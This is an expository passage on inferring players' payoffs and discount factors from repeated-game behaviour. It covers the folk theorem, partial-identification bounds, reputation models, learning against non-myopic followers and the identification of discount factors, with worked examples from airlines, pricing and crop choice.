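A player's patience affects their choices only if their actions now can influence what others do later. Selten and Chmura removed most of that influence. Each player met the same four opponents about 50 times each but couldn't recognise them, and the instructions gave the impression that there were 15 other players instead of seven. This made a reputation hard to build, so a very patient student and a very impatient one would have had almost the same reasons to choose Up or Down.

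Two-thirds of the groups also played constant-sum games, in which the players have nothing to gain from cooperating. Selten and Chmura assigned more groups to these games because many participants in a pilot study of another game had reported trying to cooperate.

Results from the other six games hint that such motives can affect the estimates. Selten and Chmura made each game from a constant-sum game by adding a fixed amount to the row player's payoff whenever the column player goes Right, and to the column player's payoff whenever the row player goes Up. These additions don't change the Nash equilibrium, but they let each player be generous to the other. In five of the six pairs, row players went Up more often in the game with the additions.

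The largest change was between Game 1 and its partner, Game 7, where the share of Left fell from 69% to 56%. The equilibrium formula for x is the same in both games, so this drop raises the estimate from 13.5 to 16.7, although the true value is 10 in both. The error of quantal regret across all eight payoffs rose from 3.0 to 4.0. However, impulse balance also predicts that row players will play Up more often in all six pairs, because the additions change which outcomes feel like losses, so the change may be unrelated to cooperation.

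Patience could have mattered more in the auction experiment, since the same five people competed 1,500 times. But they couldn't see one another's bids, which made it hard to reach an understanding or to tell who had broken it. The auctions also earned at least as much revenue as theory predicts for competing bidders, so there is no sign that the groups learned to hold prices down together.

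## Players who look ahead: what cooperation and threats do to the inference

Petrol stations and airlines, unlike the bidders in the auction experiment, see their rivals' prices and can respond the next day. To infer these firms' payoffs, an observer has to consider what they expected to happen next, which isn't in the record.

### Continuation payoffs

A player who looks ahead cares about the payoff in this round and about the *continuation payoff*, which is what they expect to earn in all later rounds given what has just been played. If both are expressed per round, the total is

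(1 − δ) × payoff now + δ × continuation payoff.

Suppose a player can cheat a partner and earn 2 today but 0 in every later round, or stay honest and earn 1 every round. At a discount factor of 0.9, cheating earns a discounted average of (1 − 0.9) × 2 = 0.2 per round, compared with 1 for honesty. At a discount factor of 0.4, cheating averages 1.2, so it is the better choice.

Strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no player would ever gain by departing from their strategy once and then returning to it. Each recorded action therefore gives one inequality for every alternative action, much as in the regret calculation. But each inequality now includes another unknown, the difference between the continuation payoffs after the two actions.

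### The folk theorem

*How much can we identify from repeated games?* (Abito and Chen, 2021) uses a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each either cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's payoffs.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | α | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

The unknown α is below 2, so defecting gives a player a higher payoff in any single round, whatever the other player does. It is also above 0.5, so two players who both cooperate do better than two who take turns exploiting each other.

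A player who always defects can't earn less than 0, and an opponent who always defects can keep them from earning more. This 0 is the player's *minimax* payoff. An outcome is *individually rational* if it gives every player more than their minimax payoff. The *folk theorem* holds that if players are patient enough, any individually rational mixture of the outcomes in the table can arise in an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game.

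An early version allowed threats that nobody would want to carry out. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that the result also holds for subgame-perfect equilibrium. In their proof for two players, both follow a plan that produces the desired payoffs. If either departs from it, they hold each other to the minimax payoff for long enough to wipe out the gain, then return to the plan. If either departs from the punishment, it starts again. With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra condition that makes it possible to reward players for punishing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simpler threat is enough. Both players defect forever after any departure, and neither can gain by stopping alone.

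The theorem allows some strange equilibria. Suppose that α is 1 and that one player always cooperates, while the other repeatedly cooperates twice and then defects once. The exploited player averages one-third of a point per round and the exploiter averages four-thirds. At a discount factor of 0.9, this is an equilibrium if any deviation would make both players defect forever. An observer who saw only their actions might think the exploited player was unusually generous. That player would have averaged four-thirds by always defecting against the same recorded actions, so an observer who assumed no regret would infer an α of at least 2.5.

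These threats work only if the players don't know which round will be the last. In a known last round, both would defect. The players would then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start. An observer who believed that two players understood this, and saw them cooperate to the end, would have to conclude that α was at least 2. But Fudenberg and Maskin show that if the players see even a small chance that an opponent is irrational in some particular way, a long game with a known end can have equilibria with payoffs close to any individually rational ones, depending on the kind of irrationality.

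### One record of cooperation, read two ways

Suppose an observer sees two players cooperate in every round. Each player earned α per round but would have earned 2 by always defecting against the same opponent's actions, so each player's regret is 2 − α. An observer who assumes no regret concludes that α is at least 2. In that case, cooperating is a best response to cooperating even in a single round, so the players never faced a dilemma.

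If the players look ahead, cooperating is worthwhile when

(1 − δ) × α + δ × v(C) ≥ (1 − δ) × 2 + δ × v(D),

where v(C) is the continuation payoff after cooperating and v(D) the one after defecting. The observer knows neither, but can limit both. Nobody can be held below 0, so v(D) is at least 0. As for v(C), the most that one player could ever get is the highest average payoff that still leaves the other with 0. To reach it, the two players cooperate in a share s of rounds and the first exploits the second in the rest. The second player gets sα − (1 − s), which is 0 when s = 1/(1 + α). The first then gets

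sα + 2(1 − s) = 3α/(1 + α).

Substituting these two limits into the inequality with a discount factor of 0.5 gives α + 3α/(1 + α) ≥ 2. Multiplying out gives α² + 2α − 2 ≥ 0, which holds when α is at least √3 − 1, or about 0.73. An observer who ignored the future would have ruled out every value between 0.73 and 2.

The bound depends heavily on the discount factor.

| Discount factor | Abito and Chen's lower bound on α | Tightest lower bound on α |
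| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Abito and Chen's bound adds nothing to the starting assumption that α is above 0.5 when the discount factor is 0.6 or higher. Very patient players would cooperate even if they gained little from it, so their cooperation is weak evidence about how much they gain.

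If the observer doesn't know the discount factor δ either, cooperation reveals only which pairs of α and δ are possible, because the players may get a lot out of cooperating or may be patient. Seeing one player sometimes cooperate while the other defects can help a little. The cooperator must expect later rounds to make up for the payoff of −1, and since no continuation payoff can reach 2, this requires δ to be more than one-third. Mutual defection rules out no pair, because it is an equilibrium for every α and δ.

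*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies Blackwell equilibria, whose strategies remain optimal for all sufficiently patient players. An observer can use them to explain behaviour without knowing the players' exact discount factor. They don't help to measure α, however, because sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation at any α between 0.5 and 2.

### Why a tighter bound exists

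Abito and Chen's calculation allows each player to expect 3α/(1 + α) after cooperating. But only one of them could get this much, because it would leave the other with 0. If both always cooperate, each can look forward to exactly α per round. The worst punishment for defecting is still 0, so cooperation is an equilibrium if and only if

α ≥ 2 × (1 − δ).

This gives the last column of the table. With a discount factor of 0.5, an α of 0.9 satisfies Abito and Chen's condition, but two such players couldn't have kept cooperating, because defecting once would have been worth 1 to either of them and cooperating only 0.9.

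In general, an observer could find the sharp set, meaning the tightest one possible, by working out every combination of payoffs that the players could reach in equilibrium and checking each against the record. Abito and Chen expect this to take too much computation in most real applications. Their method needs only the highest and lowest equilibrium payoffs, but it keeps some values that the full calculation would exclude.

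Even the tightest bound on a player's values can be too wide to be useful. The two petrol stations split the drivers evenly at 1.70 a litre, and the observer who ignored the future put their cost between 1.68 and 1.70. If undercutting would set off a price war in which both stations charge one cent more than their cost, owners with a discount factor of at least 0.5 would keep to 1.70 at any cost from zero to 1.69. Half the profit every day is worth at least as much to them as nearly all of it for one day. Owners who set prices daily probably have a discount factor very close to 1, so an observer who allows for the price war can no longer rule out the true cost of 1.50, or almost any other cost below 1.70.

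### A general method for bounding payoffs

The same reasoning works with any number of players and with actions that vary continuously, such as prices. Suppose player i chose aᵢ while the others chose a₋ᵢ. For every alternative action a′, equilibrium requires that

(1 − δ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ)] + δ × Δ ≥ 0,

where Δ is how much higher the player's continuation payoff is after aᵢ than after a′. Abito and Chen replace Δ with the largest gap between any two equilibrium payoffs. If the inequality fails even then, no equilibrium could have produced the action at the payoffs and discount factor being tested, and the observer rejects them.

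Abito (2015), in an earlier draft with the same title, points out that the folk theorem describes the range of possible continuation payoffs. The theorem usually discourages people from using repeated games to interpret data, because it allows so many outcomes. But equilibrium payoffs always lie within the feasible and individually rational range, however patient the players are, so an observer can use the ends of that range as bounds without having to find any equilibria.

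In the simple Prisoner's Dilemma, it makes no difference to these bounds whether players cooperate in 1% of rounds or 99%. Nothing varies from round to round except which equilibrium the players happen to be in, and the method makes no assumption about how they end up in one. The exact frequency becomes informative when circumstances also vary. Imagine 100 pairs of firms whose temptation to defect differs, and an observer who knows how this temptation is distributed. For a given α and δ, the observer counts the pairs in which cooperation is possible with the most favourable continuation payoffs. The observer also counts those in which cooperation is the best choice even with the least favourable ones. The observed frequency has to lie between the two:

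share where cooperation is unavoidable ≤ share that cooperate ≤ share where it is possible.

If cooperation is unavoidable in 20 pairs and possible in 70, the observer would reject this α and δ if 85 pairs cooperated, but not if 50 did. The approach allows different pairs to be in different equilibria, an advantage over methods that require every market to play the same one. Abito and Chen suggest using it to detect collusion among firms.

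They later extended it to games in which circumstances change over time, in *A Partial Identification Framework for Dynamic Games* (2023). The code that Abito and Chen (2022) released with that paper builds on an algorithm by Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov for games of this type. A related approach bounds predictions instead of payoffs. *Robust predictions in dynamic policy games* works out which outcomes are consistent with some subgame-perfect equilibrium, given what has happened so far, and uses this to put an upper bound on the probability of a government debt crisis.

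An observer who assumes more can sometimes infer a single value. In one version of the game in Abito's draft, mutual cooperation pays α, defecting on a cooperator pays 10, and mutual defection pays 0. Even if the observer knows that the players punish any defection by defecting forever, and that their discount factor is 0.7, the observer can infer from their cooperation only that α is above 3. But suppose the observer compares many pairs with different known discount factors and finds that those above 0.6 cooperate and those below don't. At 0.6, cooperating and defecting must then be equally good, so α is 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4. This inference assumes that every pair cooperates whenever the threat of permanent defection makes cooperation possible. If some patient pairs were stuck in mutual defection, the observer could put the threshold too high and α too low.

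### Games with random shocks

Szydłowski (2022), in *Empirical Framework for Two-Player Repeated Games with Random States*, lets payoffs vary at random from one round to the next. Two players each choose between two actions, such as serving a market or staying out. They see the random part of the payoffs before they choose, but the observer never does. Given the continuation payoffs, which are what the players expect from later rounds, each round is like a one-shot game with those payoffs added. For each candidate value, the observer checks whether any equilibrium continuation payoffs could have produced the recorded frequencies of actions.

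Because this method tests whole combinations of continuation payoffs, in theory it gives the sharp set, whereas Abito and Chen's method gives worst-case bounds. But to keep the computation manageable, Szydłowski also uses only the highest and lowest continuation payoffs, which loses some precision. The method requires the observer to know the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks. It also assumes that each combination of actions has the same probability in every round, which would exclude an arrangement that gradually breaks down.

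In one simulated game, two firms decided whether to enter a market where each would earn 1 on average if both entered and 2.25 if it entered alone. The observer knew the ratio between these payoffs but not their size. With unlimited data, the observer would be able to narrow the payoff when both entered, whose true value was 1, to between 0.92 and 1.10 at a discount factor of 0.55, and to between 0.76 and 1.89 at 0.75. The range is again wider when the firms are more patient, but here it is still informative.

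Szydłowski then studied American Airlines and Southwest Airlines on 244 routes to and from Dallas between 1993 and 2017. One aim was to measure the effect of the Wright Amendment, a 1979 law that limited flights from Love Field, one of the city's airports, to Texas and a few other states. The restrictions eased from 2006 and ended in 2014. The table gives 95% confidence ranges for three influences on an airline's profit from serving a route, in the model's own units.

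| | One-shot play | Discount factor 0.75 | Discount factor 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Having no rival on the route | −0.22 to 0.00 | −37 to 34 | −60 to 34 |
| Wright Amendment | −1.39 to −1.32 | −0.66 to −0.53 | −0.67 to −0.53 |
| Size of the market | 0.31 to 0.36 | 0.32 to 0.43 | 0.32 to 0.44 |

Taken literally, the first row of the one-shot column implies that an airline did no better alone than with a rival, which is hard to believe. Allowing for threats and collusion removes that implication, but leaves the effect of a rival almost undetermined. The estimated effect of market size barely changes. Threats could lead to the same behavior as almost any effect that the airlines have on each other's profits, but they don't explain as easily why airlines prefer routes between large cities. The ranges in the lower rows are probably also narrow because Szydłowski assumes that the airlines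 were in the same equilibrium on every route.

The estimated effect of the law falls by more than half when the model assumes that the airlines look ahead. American flew alone on 65% of the unrestricted routes but only 4% of the restricted ones, and a one-shot model has to attribute nearly all of this difference to the law. If the airlines look ahead, Southwest may have stayed off some unrestricted routes as part of a collusive arrangement. The one-shot model predicts that keeping the law would have raised the share of restricted routes with no service from either airline by 23 to 34 percentage points. At a discount factor of 0.75, the predicted increase is 0 to 10 points.

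Szydłowski's data are quarterly, so a discount factor of 0.75 means an airline values a dollar of profit a year from now at 32 cents. At 0.95 it would value that dollar at 81 cents, which seems more realistic for a large company. The estimated effect of the law is almost the same with either discount factor.

### Whether threats are what keeps people cooperating

The bounds on α assume that players cooperate because they expect it to pay off later. Experiments give this mixed support. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2021) reanalysed 12 experiments on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found that fewer people were defectors when the discount factor was higher, as expected if people look ahead. But they found that people look only a limited distance ahead, and that the values people placed on different situations were compatible with a dislike of unequal outcomes. *The Ghost in the Machine* describes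 an attempt to infer people's strategies from their choices in a series of such experiments. The inferred strategies punished defection, but too mildly to support cooperation in equilibrium.

Some of these people may therefore have cooperated because they liked doing so, in which case their true α was higher than the money the experimenter paid them for mutual cooperation. Someone who considers only the next round or two has less reason to fear punishment than the experimenter's discount factor implies, so an observer who used that discount factor would accept values of α too low to explain this person's cooperation. For people like this, the right lower bound on α may lie between the bound based on threats and the bound of 2 from one-shot play.

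### What players would do against every strategy

The folk theorem implies that patience makes it harder to infer payoffs from play. Yet Lee and Stewart need patient players to prove that best responses to every possible strategy reveal payoffs up to scale and zero point.

Game 1 can illustrate why. These are the two versions of the row player's payoffs that no one-shot best response could tell apart.

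| | Left, version 1 | Right, version 1 | Left, version 2 | Right, version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 12 | 0 | 29 | −20 |
| Down | 9 | 10 | 23 | 0 |

Suppose they play twice. The column player goes Left in the first round. In the second, the column player goes Left again if the row player chose Down in the first round, and Right if the row player chose Up. The row player has to decide whether to give up something in the first round to get Left in the second.

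In version 1, the row player gets 12 and then at most 10 by choosing Up first, or 9 and then at most 12 by choosing Down first. Choosing Down loses 3 now to gain 2 later, so Up is better at any discount factor. In version 2, Up gives 29 and then at most 0, while Down gives 23 and then at most 29, so Down is better if the discount factor is above 6/29, or about 0.21. A reasonably patient row player's first choice would therefore reveal which version is true.

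The amounts added for Left and Right cancel in a one-shot game, but they matter here because the row player's first action affects what the column player does later.

Smaller differences take more rounds to reveal. In version 1, the row player would also give up 3 to get Left if the reward lasted two rounds instead of one, as long as the discount factor was above about 0.82. An observer who knew the discount factor could measure how much more Left is worth than Right by varying the reward until the row player was indifferent. Doubling every payoff, or adding the same amount to all four, would still not change the row player's choices, because it affects the total payoffs of all their strategies in the same way.

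Lee and Stewart's result doesn't contradict the folk theorem, because the two apply to observers with different information. The difficulty described by the folk theorem arises when the observer sees only the path that the players actually took. Return to the two players who always cooperate, with a discount factor of 0.5. Their record is consistent with any α from 1 to 2. Lee and Stewart's observer would also know what each player would do against an opponent who punishes a defection by defecting for n rounds and then forgives it. Defecting would pay 2 followed by n rounds of 0, whereas cooperating would pay α in all of those rounds. The player therefore cooperates if

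α × (1 + δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) ≥ 2.

| Length of punishment | Lowest α at which the player cooperates |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.00 |
| 1 round | 1.33 |
| 2 rounds | 1.14 |
| 3 rounds | 1.07 |
| Forever | 1.00 |

If two rounds of punishment would deter the player but one round wouldn't, α must be between 1.14 and 1.33. Other strategies, such as randomly punishing only some defections, would narrow this range.

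Real records seldom contain such information. Abito and Chen object that a best response to a repeated-game strategy specifies an action after every possible history, including those that never occur. Two players who have always cooperated have never shown how either would react to a defection, or how long a punishment would have to last to deter them from defecting. If one defected, the observer would learn something about the other's response, but only to that defection.

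## When one side is more patient than the other

The bounds on what cooperating players gain rest on the assumption that both players have the same discount factor. In many long relationships, one side is more patient than the other. A restaurant may plan for decades while each tourist eats there once, and a platform usually outlasts most of its users.

Researchers make different assumptions about which player is more patient. Regret-based estimators require no such assumption because they hold the other players' actions fixed. In models of reputation, the player under study is assumed to be more patient than their opponents. In research on learning through interaction, where the observer plays against the person it is learning about, the observer is often assumed to be more patient. The direction of the gap matters for inference because an impatient player has less reason to give up payoffs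 today to influence what others do tomorrow.

### A firm that keeps choosing the costlier action

Suppose a firm serves a new customer in every round. The firm chooses high or low effort while the customer chooses a premium or a basic product. Each customer knows how much effort the firm made in every earlier round.

| Payoff to the firm | Customer buys premium | Customer buys basic |
| --- | --- | --- |
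| High effort | 2 | 0 |
| Low effort | 3 | 1 |

The firm always earns 1 more from low effort than from high effort. The customer wants the premium product only if the chance of high effort is at least 50%. If they played the game once, the firm would choose low effort, the customer would buy the basic product, and the firm would earn 1.

Now suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that the firm is committed to high effort, perhaps because its owner would never do shoddy work. A customer who buys the basic product must think that high effort is at most 50% likely. If the firm then makes a high effort, the probability that it is committed at least doubles, by Bayes' rule. Six doublings raise this probability from 1% to 64%, and from then on every customer buys the premium product. An uncommitted firm that always makes a high effort therefore loses at most six premium sales. Even if it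 loses the first six, it averages at least 2 × δ⁶ per round, which is 1.88 at a discount factor of 0.99.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a general version of this in 1989. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (Li and Pei, 2021) restates the result: in every equilibrium, a sufficiently patient player gets nearly as much as they would by openly committing to their best single action, or more. The opponents must be short-sighted and give some positive probability, however small, to the player being committed to that action.

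An analyst who sees the firm make a high effort in every round, and assumes that it considers only the current round, will conclude that the cost of effort is zero or negative, when it is actually 1. Regret-based methods lead to the same mistake because they hold the customers' purchases fixed. With those purchases fixed, always choosing low effort would have saved the firm the cost of effort in every round, so its regret per round equals that cost if the cost is positive, and zero otherwise. With candidate costs spread evenly from −3 to 3 and λ = 3, the quantal regret estimate is about −1.3.

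An analyst who knows that the firm looks ahead would conclude much less. The worst that can follow from a low effort is that all later customers buy the basic product. If effort costs c, always making a high effort pays 3 − c per round, while giving it up pays 3 once and then 1 per round. High effort is worthwhile if

3 − c ≥ (1 − δ) × 3 + δ × 1, or c ≤ 2δ.

At a discount factor of 0.9, the cost of effort could be anything up to 1.8. This range now includes the true value, but we can't tell from the firm's perfect record where in the range the cost lies.

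### What the frequency of high effort implies

A patient firm doesn't have to make a high effort every time. Li and Pei work out how often it must do so. Let m be the lowest chance of high effort at which customers buy the premium product, and k the cost of effort divided by what the firm gains when a customer buys premium instead of basic. For a very patient firm, the share of rounds with high effort can be anything from

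m(1 − k) / (1 − mk)

up to 1, with earlier rounds counting for slightly more because of discounting. In the example, m is 0.5 and k is 1/2, so the lowest share is one-third.

The lower limit exists because the firm can always get about 2 per round by imitating a committed firm, so it won't accept less. To earn 2 with the least effort, the firm divides the rounds into two groups. In two-thirds of them, it makes a high effort half the time, which is just enough for customers to buy the premium product, and earns 2.5 on average. In the rest, it makes a low effort, sells the basic product and earns 1. Its overall average is 2, and it makes a high effort in only one-third of the rounds. Li and Pei prove that equilibria close to this limit exist, and that no equilibrium goes below it if the firm is patient enough.

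Rearranging the formula gives a lower bound on the cost of effort. The table applies when the analyst knows all the payoffs except this cost.

| Share of rounds with high effort | Cost, if the firm is short-sighted | Cost, if the firm is very patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 or less | no lower bound |
| 50% | 0 | at least 0 |
| 40% | 0 | at least 0.67 |
| 33% | 0 | at least 1.00 |
| 20% | 0 | at least 1.50 |

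A short-sighted firm would choose both levels of effort only if they were equally profitable, so an analyst who assumes the firm is short-sighted will estimate the cost of effort at zero in every row but the first. If the firm is patient, infrequent effort shows that effort is expensive, since the firm would otherwise have done better by building a reputation. Frequent effort by a patient firm reveals little about the cost.

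Li and Pei point out that this bound applies only to the expected frequency of high effort, averaged over everything that could happen in the equilibrium. A firm that mixes its actions might by chance produce a record outside the range, so one record can't test the theory. They suggest studying a chain store with branches in many separate markets, where customers know only what their own branch has done. The distribution of behaviour across branches then shows how the firm mixes.

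Even precise frequencies may not separate firms with different costs. Pei (2021), in *Repeated Incomplete Information Games with Discounting*, considers a similar game in which no firm is committed to anything, but only the firm knows its cost of effort. Suppose the cost could be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and customers buy only if high effort is at least 50% likely. In the equilibria that give a patient firm nearly the highest payoffs it can get, firms with costs of 0.4 and 0.6 both choose high effort in about half of the rounds in which customers buy. Only the firm with the lowest cost may do so more often, and only the firm with the highest cost may do so less often. The frequency in these equilibria mainly reflects what customers demand, so an observer would need something else, such as the order of the firm's actions, to distinguish a cost of 0.4 from one of 0.6.

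A change in the opponents' payoffs can also change a patient player's behaviour, even if the player's own payoffs stay the same. In another of Li and Pei's games, an incumbent firm can fight potential entrants by cutting its prices. Suppose that entrants stay out if a fight is at least 50% likely, and that low prices cost the incumbent half of its profit from having the market to itself. A very patient incumbent then fights in at least one-third of rounds. If a government subsidy makes entrants stay out only when a fight is at least 90% likely, that minimum rises to 82%. With a slightly larger subsidy, entrants come in whatever the incumbent does, and it stops fighting. An observer who looked only at the incumbent might think that it had come to value fighting more, and then less.

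### When a reputation isn't worth having

These results depend on the game. In Game 1, if the row player were known for always going Down, the column player would always go Left and the row player would earn 9 per round. But the row player can guarantee 9.09 per round against any opponent by going Up one time in eleven, so even a very patient row player would not benefit from that reputation. Li and Pei exclude such games, and also games where the committed action is already a best response in a single round.

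The results also depend on the gap in patience. Pei describes work by Cripps and Thomas (2003) on two long-lived players, one of whom has private information about their own payoffs. If both are very patient, the informed player can get almost any payoff that meets some basic conditions, much as in the folk theorem. If the uninformed player is less patient, the possible payoffs can be limited further, because that player won't accept losses now for gains much later. Researchers have worked out these limits only for some classes of games. An observer who knows that the opponents are impatient can therefore sometimes narrow the range of continuation payoffs, and so the range of values that fit the record.

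### Players who hide their values from a learner

In the reputation models, the patient player wants to influence what customers expect, but a player may also want to influence the observer. Suppose a seller charges 6 for a weekly delivery that is worth 10 to the buyer. If the buyer accepts, the seller will raise the price to 9 for good, and if she refuses, the seller will cut it to 3 for good. Accepting gives her 4 this week and 1 in each later week. Refusing gives her nothing this week and 7 in each later week, so she refuses if her discount factor is above 0.4. An observer who assumed she was considering only this week's payoff would conclude that the delivery was worth less than 6 to her.

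Besides paying people to be truthful, a learner can discourage hiding by reacting slowly. If this week's choice affected the price only after 26 weeks, a buyer with a discount factor of 0.9 would accept, because the later savings would be worth less to her than the 4 she would give up now.

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) turn this into a general method in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*. In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to an action and a follower responds after seeing it. The leader is the learner, and knows the follower's possible actions but not the follower's payoffs. The follower knows how the leader's learning program works. The follower is also less patient, because it discounts the future while the leader counts every round equally.

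Suppose the program ignores each response for D rounds, and the follower's payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Whatever the follower could gain by misleading the program comes at least D rounds later, and everything from then on is worth at most

ε = δᴰ + δᴰ⁺¹ + δᴰ⁺² + … = δᴰ / (1 − δ).

A rational follower therefore never gives up more than ε in the current round. The delay needed for a given ε is at most T × ln(T/ε) rounds, rounded up, where T = 1/(1 − δ) is roughly how many rounds ahead the follower looks. The table gives this delay for an ε of 0.01, or 1% of the payoff range.

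| Follower's discount factor | Delay in rounds |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 922 |
| 0.999 | 11,513 |

If each round is a day, the last delay is over 31 years. No delay is enough for a follower who cares as much about the distant future as about today.

Each response now gives the observer an inequality: the follower's payoff from the chosen action must be within ε of the best payoff available in that round. This is a revealed-preference test with a tolerance of ε, which the observer can calculate from the delay and the follower's discount factor, whereas in the regret-based methods the observer has to judge how much regret is believable.

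The program must still cope with small errors, which can matter a lot to the leader. In one application, a defender divides guards among several targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. When two targets are almost equally attractive, an error of ε can lead the attacker to choose the wrong one. Haghtalab and colleagues infer from each attack that the best defence protects the attacked target at least about as well as the current defence does. Raising these minimum levels of protection step by step leads to a nearly optimal defence, without the defender having to recover all of the attacker's payoffs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of attacks needed grows in proportion to the number of targets, whereas with the best earlier method it grew with the cube of the number of targets.

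Delay increases the leader's loss because the leader keeps using outdated plans. In the attack problem, Haghtalab and colleagues limit this loss by planning actions in batches, so the total includes a term proportional to T but not one proportional to T times the length of the game. If the leader doesn't know the follower's discount factor, it can run several versions of the program with longer and longer delays and combine what they learn, but its loss is then larger.

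### Learning from someone equally patient

*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the follower is less patient. It starts from a well-known pricing result, which it calls the No Learning Theorem. A seller announces a pricing policy in advance and then repeatedly sells to one buyer, whose value never changes. If the two are equally patient, no policy that reacts to the buyer's choices earns more on average than charging the best single price in every round.

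In one of their examples, the buyer's value is 8, 35 or 96 with equal probability. The best fixed price is 96, which earns 32 per round on average. If the seller instead started at 96 and dropped to 35 after a refusal, the average over two rounds would be less than 12 per round. A buyer with a value of 96 gains nothing by accepting the first price, and gains 61 in the second round by refusing it, so all three types of buyer would refuse at first.

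The fixed price is also bad for inference, since it reveals only whether the buyer's value is at least 96. Buyers with values of 8 and 35 both refuse in every round, so their actions don't distinguish them. A seller who wanted to tell them apart would have to accept lower revenue.

Albert and colleagues argue that pricing is an unusual case. They show that a leader can profit from learning if the game lasts long enough, some types of follower respond to the best fixed strategy in ways that no other type does, and the leader would treat those types differently once it had identified them. In their proof, the leader acts on what it has learned only in the last round. A follower pretending to be another type would then have to make inferior choices in every earlier round for a single reward at the end, so even a fully patient follower may find that hiding is not worthwhile. In games with randomly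 drawn follower payoffs, the probability that the leader can profit from learning approaches 1 as the number of types grows, under mild conditions.

The pricing example shows a similar effect if the seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61. The best fixed policy is a lottery over these prices that averages 35 and earns 23.3 per round. The seller can earn 26.2 by charging 61 in the first round and offering that lottery in the second only if the buyer refuses. A buyer with a value of 96 now gains 35 by accepting the first price, but refusing it would save her only 26 in the second round, so she accepts and reveals her value.

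All of this requires the leader to keep its promises. Albert and colleagues mention the *ratchet effect*, which arises when the leader can't. A worker who meets a target easily may face a higher one next year, and so has a reason to produce less than they comfortably could. An observer who ignored this would overestimate how much the worker dislikes effort.

### Estimating patience from choices

So far the observer has had to know or assume how patient each player is. Researchers who study how people and firms make decisions over time usually fix the discount factor at some plausible value, as Szydłowski did for the airlines. Abbring and Daljord (2018) explain in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that researchers do this because choices alone don't identify the discount factor, as John Rust showed in 1994 and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002.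 For any discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, some payoffs explain the choices perfectly.

A driver who collects loyalty points can illustrate this. Suppose her choices follow the logit formula with a precision of 1, and each purchase of petrol raises her expected payoff next week by 2. Then

ln(chance of buying / chance of not buying) = payoff from buying now + δ × 2.

If she buys 73% of the time, the left side is about 1. With a discount factor of 0, buying must be worth 1 to her now. With a discount factor of 0.5, it is worth nothing to her now, and with 0.9 it is worth −0.8, so she buys only for the points. As with the hard-working firm, the sign of the immediate payoff that the observer infers depends on how patient the observer thinks she is.

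An *exclusion restriction* can solve this problem. This is an assumption that something affects the player's future payoffs but not their current ones. Suppose that when the driver is close to a reward, a purchase raises next week's payoff by 3 instead of 2, but the petrol is worth the same to her. If she now buys 87% of the time, the left side is about 1.9. Increasing the future gain by 1 has raised it by 0.9, so her discount factor is 0.9 and her payoff from buying now is −0.8.

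Abbring and Daljord give an example from American drug insurance. Under one price schedule, patients paid 25% of the cost of their drugs until their spending for the year reached $2,510, and then the full cost until it reached $5,726. A patient who thinks only about the present would cut back after crossing the first threshold, while one who looks ahead would start cutting back as they approached it. Two patients below the threshold pay the same for a drug today even if one is closer to it, so a difference in how they buy may show how much they care about later costs.

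However, a restriction of this kind doesn't always identify a single discount factor. In the driver's case, the future gains of 2 and 3 were known, but such gains usually depend on the discount factor too, because they include payoffs from further ahead. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same choices equally well. The player may care little about a large difference in future payoffs, or a lot about a small one. Abbring and Daljord prove that, under a mild condition, only finitely many discount factors remain possible if the observer rules out values very close to 1. At most one remains possible if the effects of a choice disappear after one further round in which the player takes a particular action.

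Magnac and Thesmar proposed a restriction that gives a single discount factor, but it concerns the difference in payoff between two particular sequences of choices, and Abbring and Daljord argue that it is hard to tell whether it holds in practice. Both approaches also require the observer to know the distribution of the random part of payoffs. If that distribution could be almost anything, every discount factor again fits the observed choices.

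People may also discount the next round more steeply than later ones, which economists call *present bias*. The observer must then estimate two discount parameters and, according to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), needs at least two exclusion restrictions to do so.

### Separate discount factors for each player

*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) extends this work to games and allows each firm to have its own discount factor, so an observer could check which side is more patient instead of assuming it.

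The main restriction is that a firm's current profit doesn't depend on what its rivals did in the previous period. Those earlier actions still matter to the firm because they help it predict what its rivals will do next. If the observer also knows the firm's payoff from staying out of the market, the restriction is just enough to recover its other payoffs for any given discount factor. To find the discount factor, the observer needs a further restriction, such as assuming that profit depends on how many rivals are active but not on which ones. That assumption helps only if there are at least three firms, and even then several discount factors may fit.

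The firms must also play a single equilibrium in which they respond only to current conditions and to everyone's actions in the previous period. This excludes threats that depend on a longer history, and those threats are often why researchers ask how patient firms are.

Hao and colleagues tested their approach for single decision-makers on crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. Planting corn this year affects how well corn will grow next year, so a farmer's choice depends partly on patience. They assumed only that a farmer's payoff from a crop doesn't fall when the crop becomes more profitable on the market. For fields where corn followed corn about 40% of the time, they could place the discount factor between 0.68 and 0.85. Most studies assume a value between 0.9 and 0.99, although Hao and colleagues note that studies that estimate it often find lower values.

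### Foresight at a road crossing

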